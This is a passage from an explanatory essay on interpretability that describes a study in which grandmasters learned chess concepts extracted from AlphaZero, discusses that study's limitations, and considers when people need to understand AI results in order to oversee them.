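Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, considers such an outcome unacceptable for science. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he expects computers to produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand, a prospect he calls the "dystopia of future science". But he hopes that other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

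Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tested whether people can pick up what a network has learned even when nobody can put it into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. They searched its activity for directions linked to plans several moves long. They kept the directions that contained something absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

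Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards. A grandmaster did not learn another concept, playing for space while having fewer pieces or pawns,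 and found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but not in a later one.

The study was small, with each grandmaster seeing three or four concepts and four puzzles for each, or 12 to 16 puzzles per test. Together they solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 after. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they grasped some of the reasons behind the moves, but it is hard to tell how completely. The method may also be difficult to use elsewhere, because science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists would want to be able to explain their methods to each other.

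Whether people need to understand an answer depends on what they want it for. Someone who wants to know how often a classifier will fail on ships in dry dock could use an estimate they can't follow, if they had good reason to trust the procedure behind it. Simon and colleagues argue that people will have to oversee AI systems to some extent, unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and that a theory people can read would help with this oversight. A coarse theory can be short, which makes it easier to read. Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation of a scaling exponent takes four steps, whereas ARC allows its explanation of a billion-parameter model to be about as long as the list of parameters.
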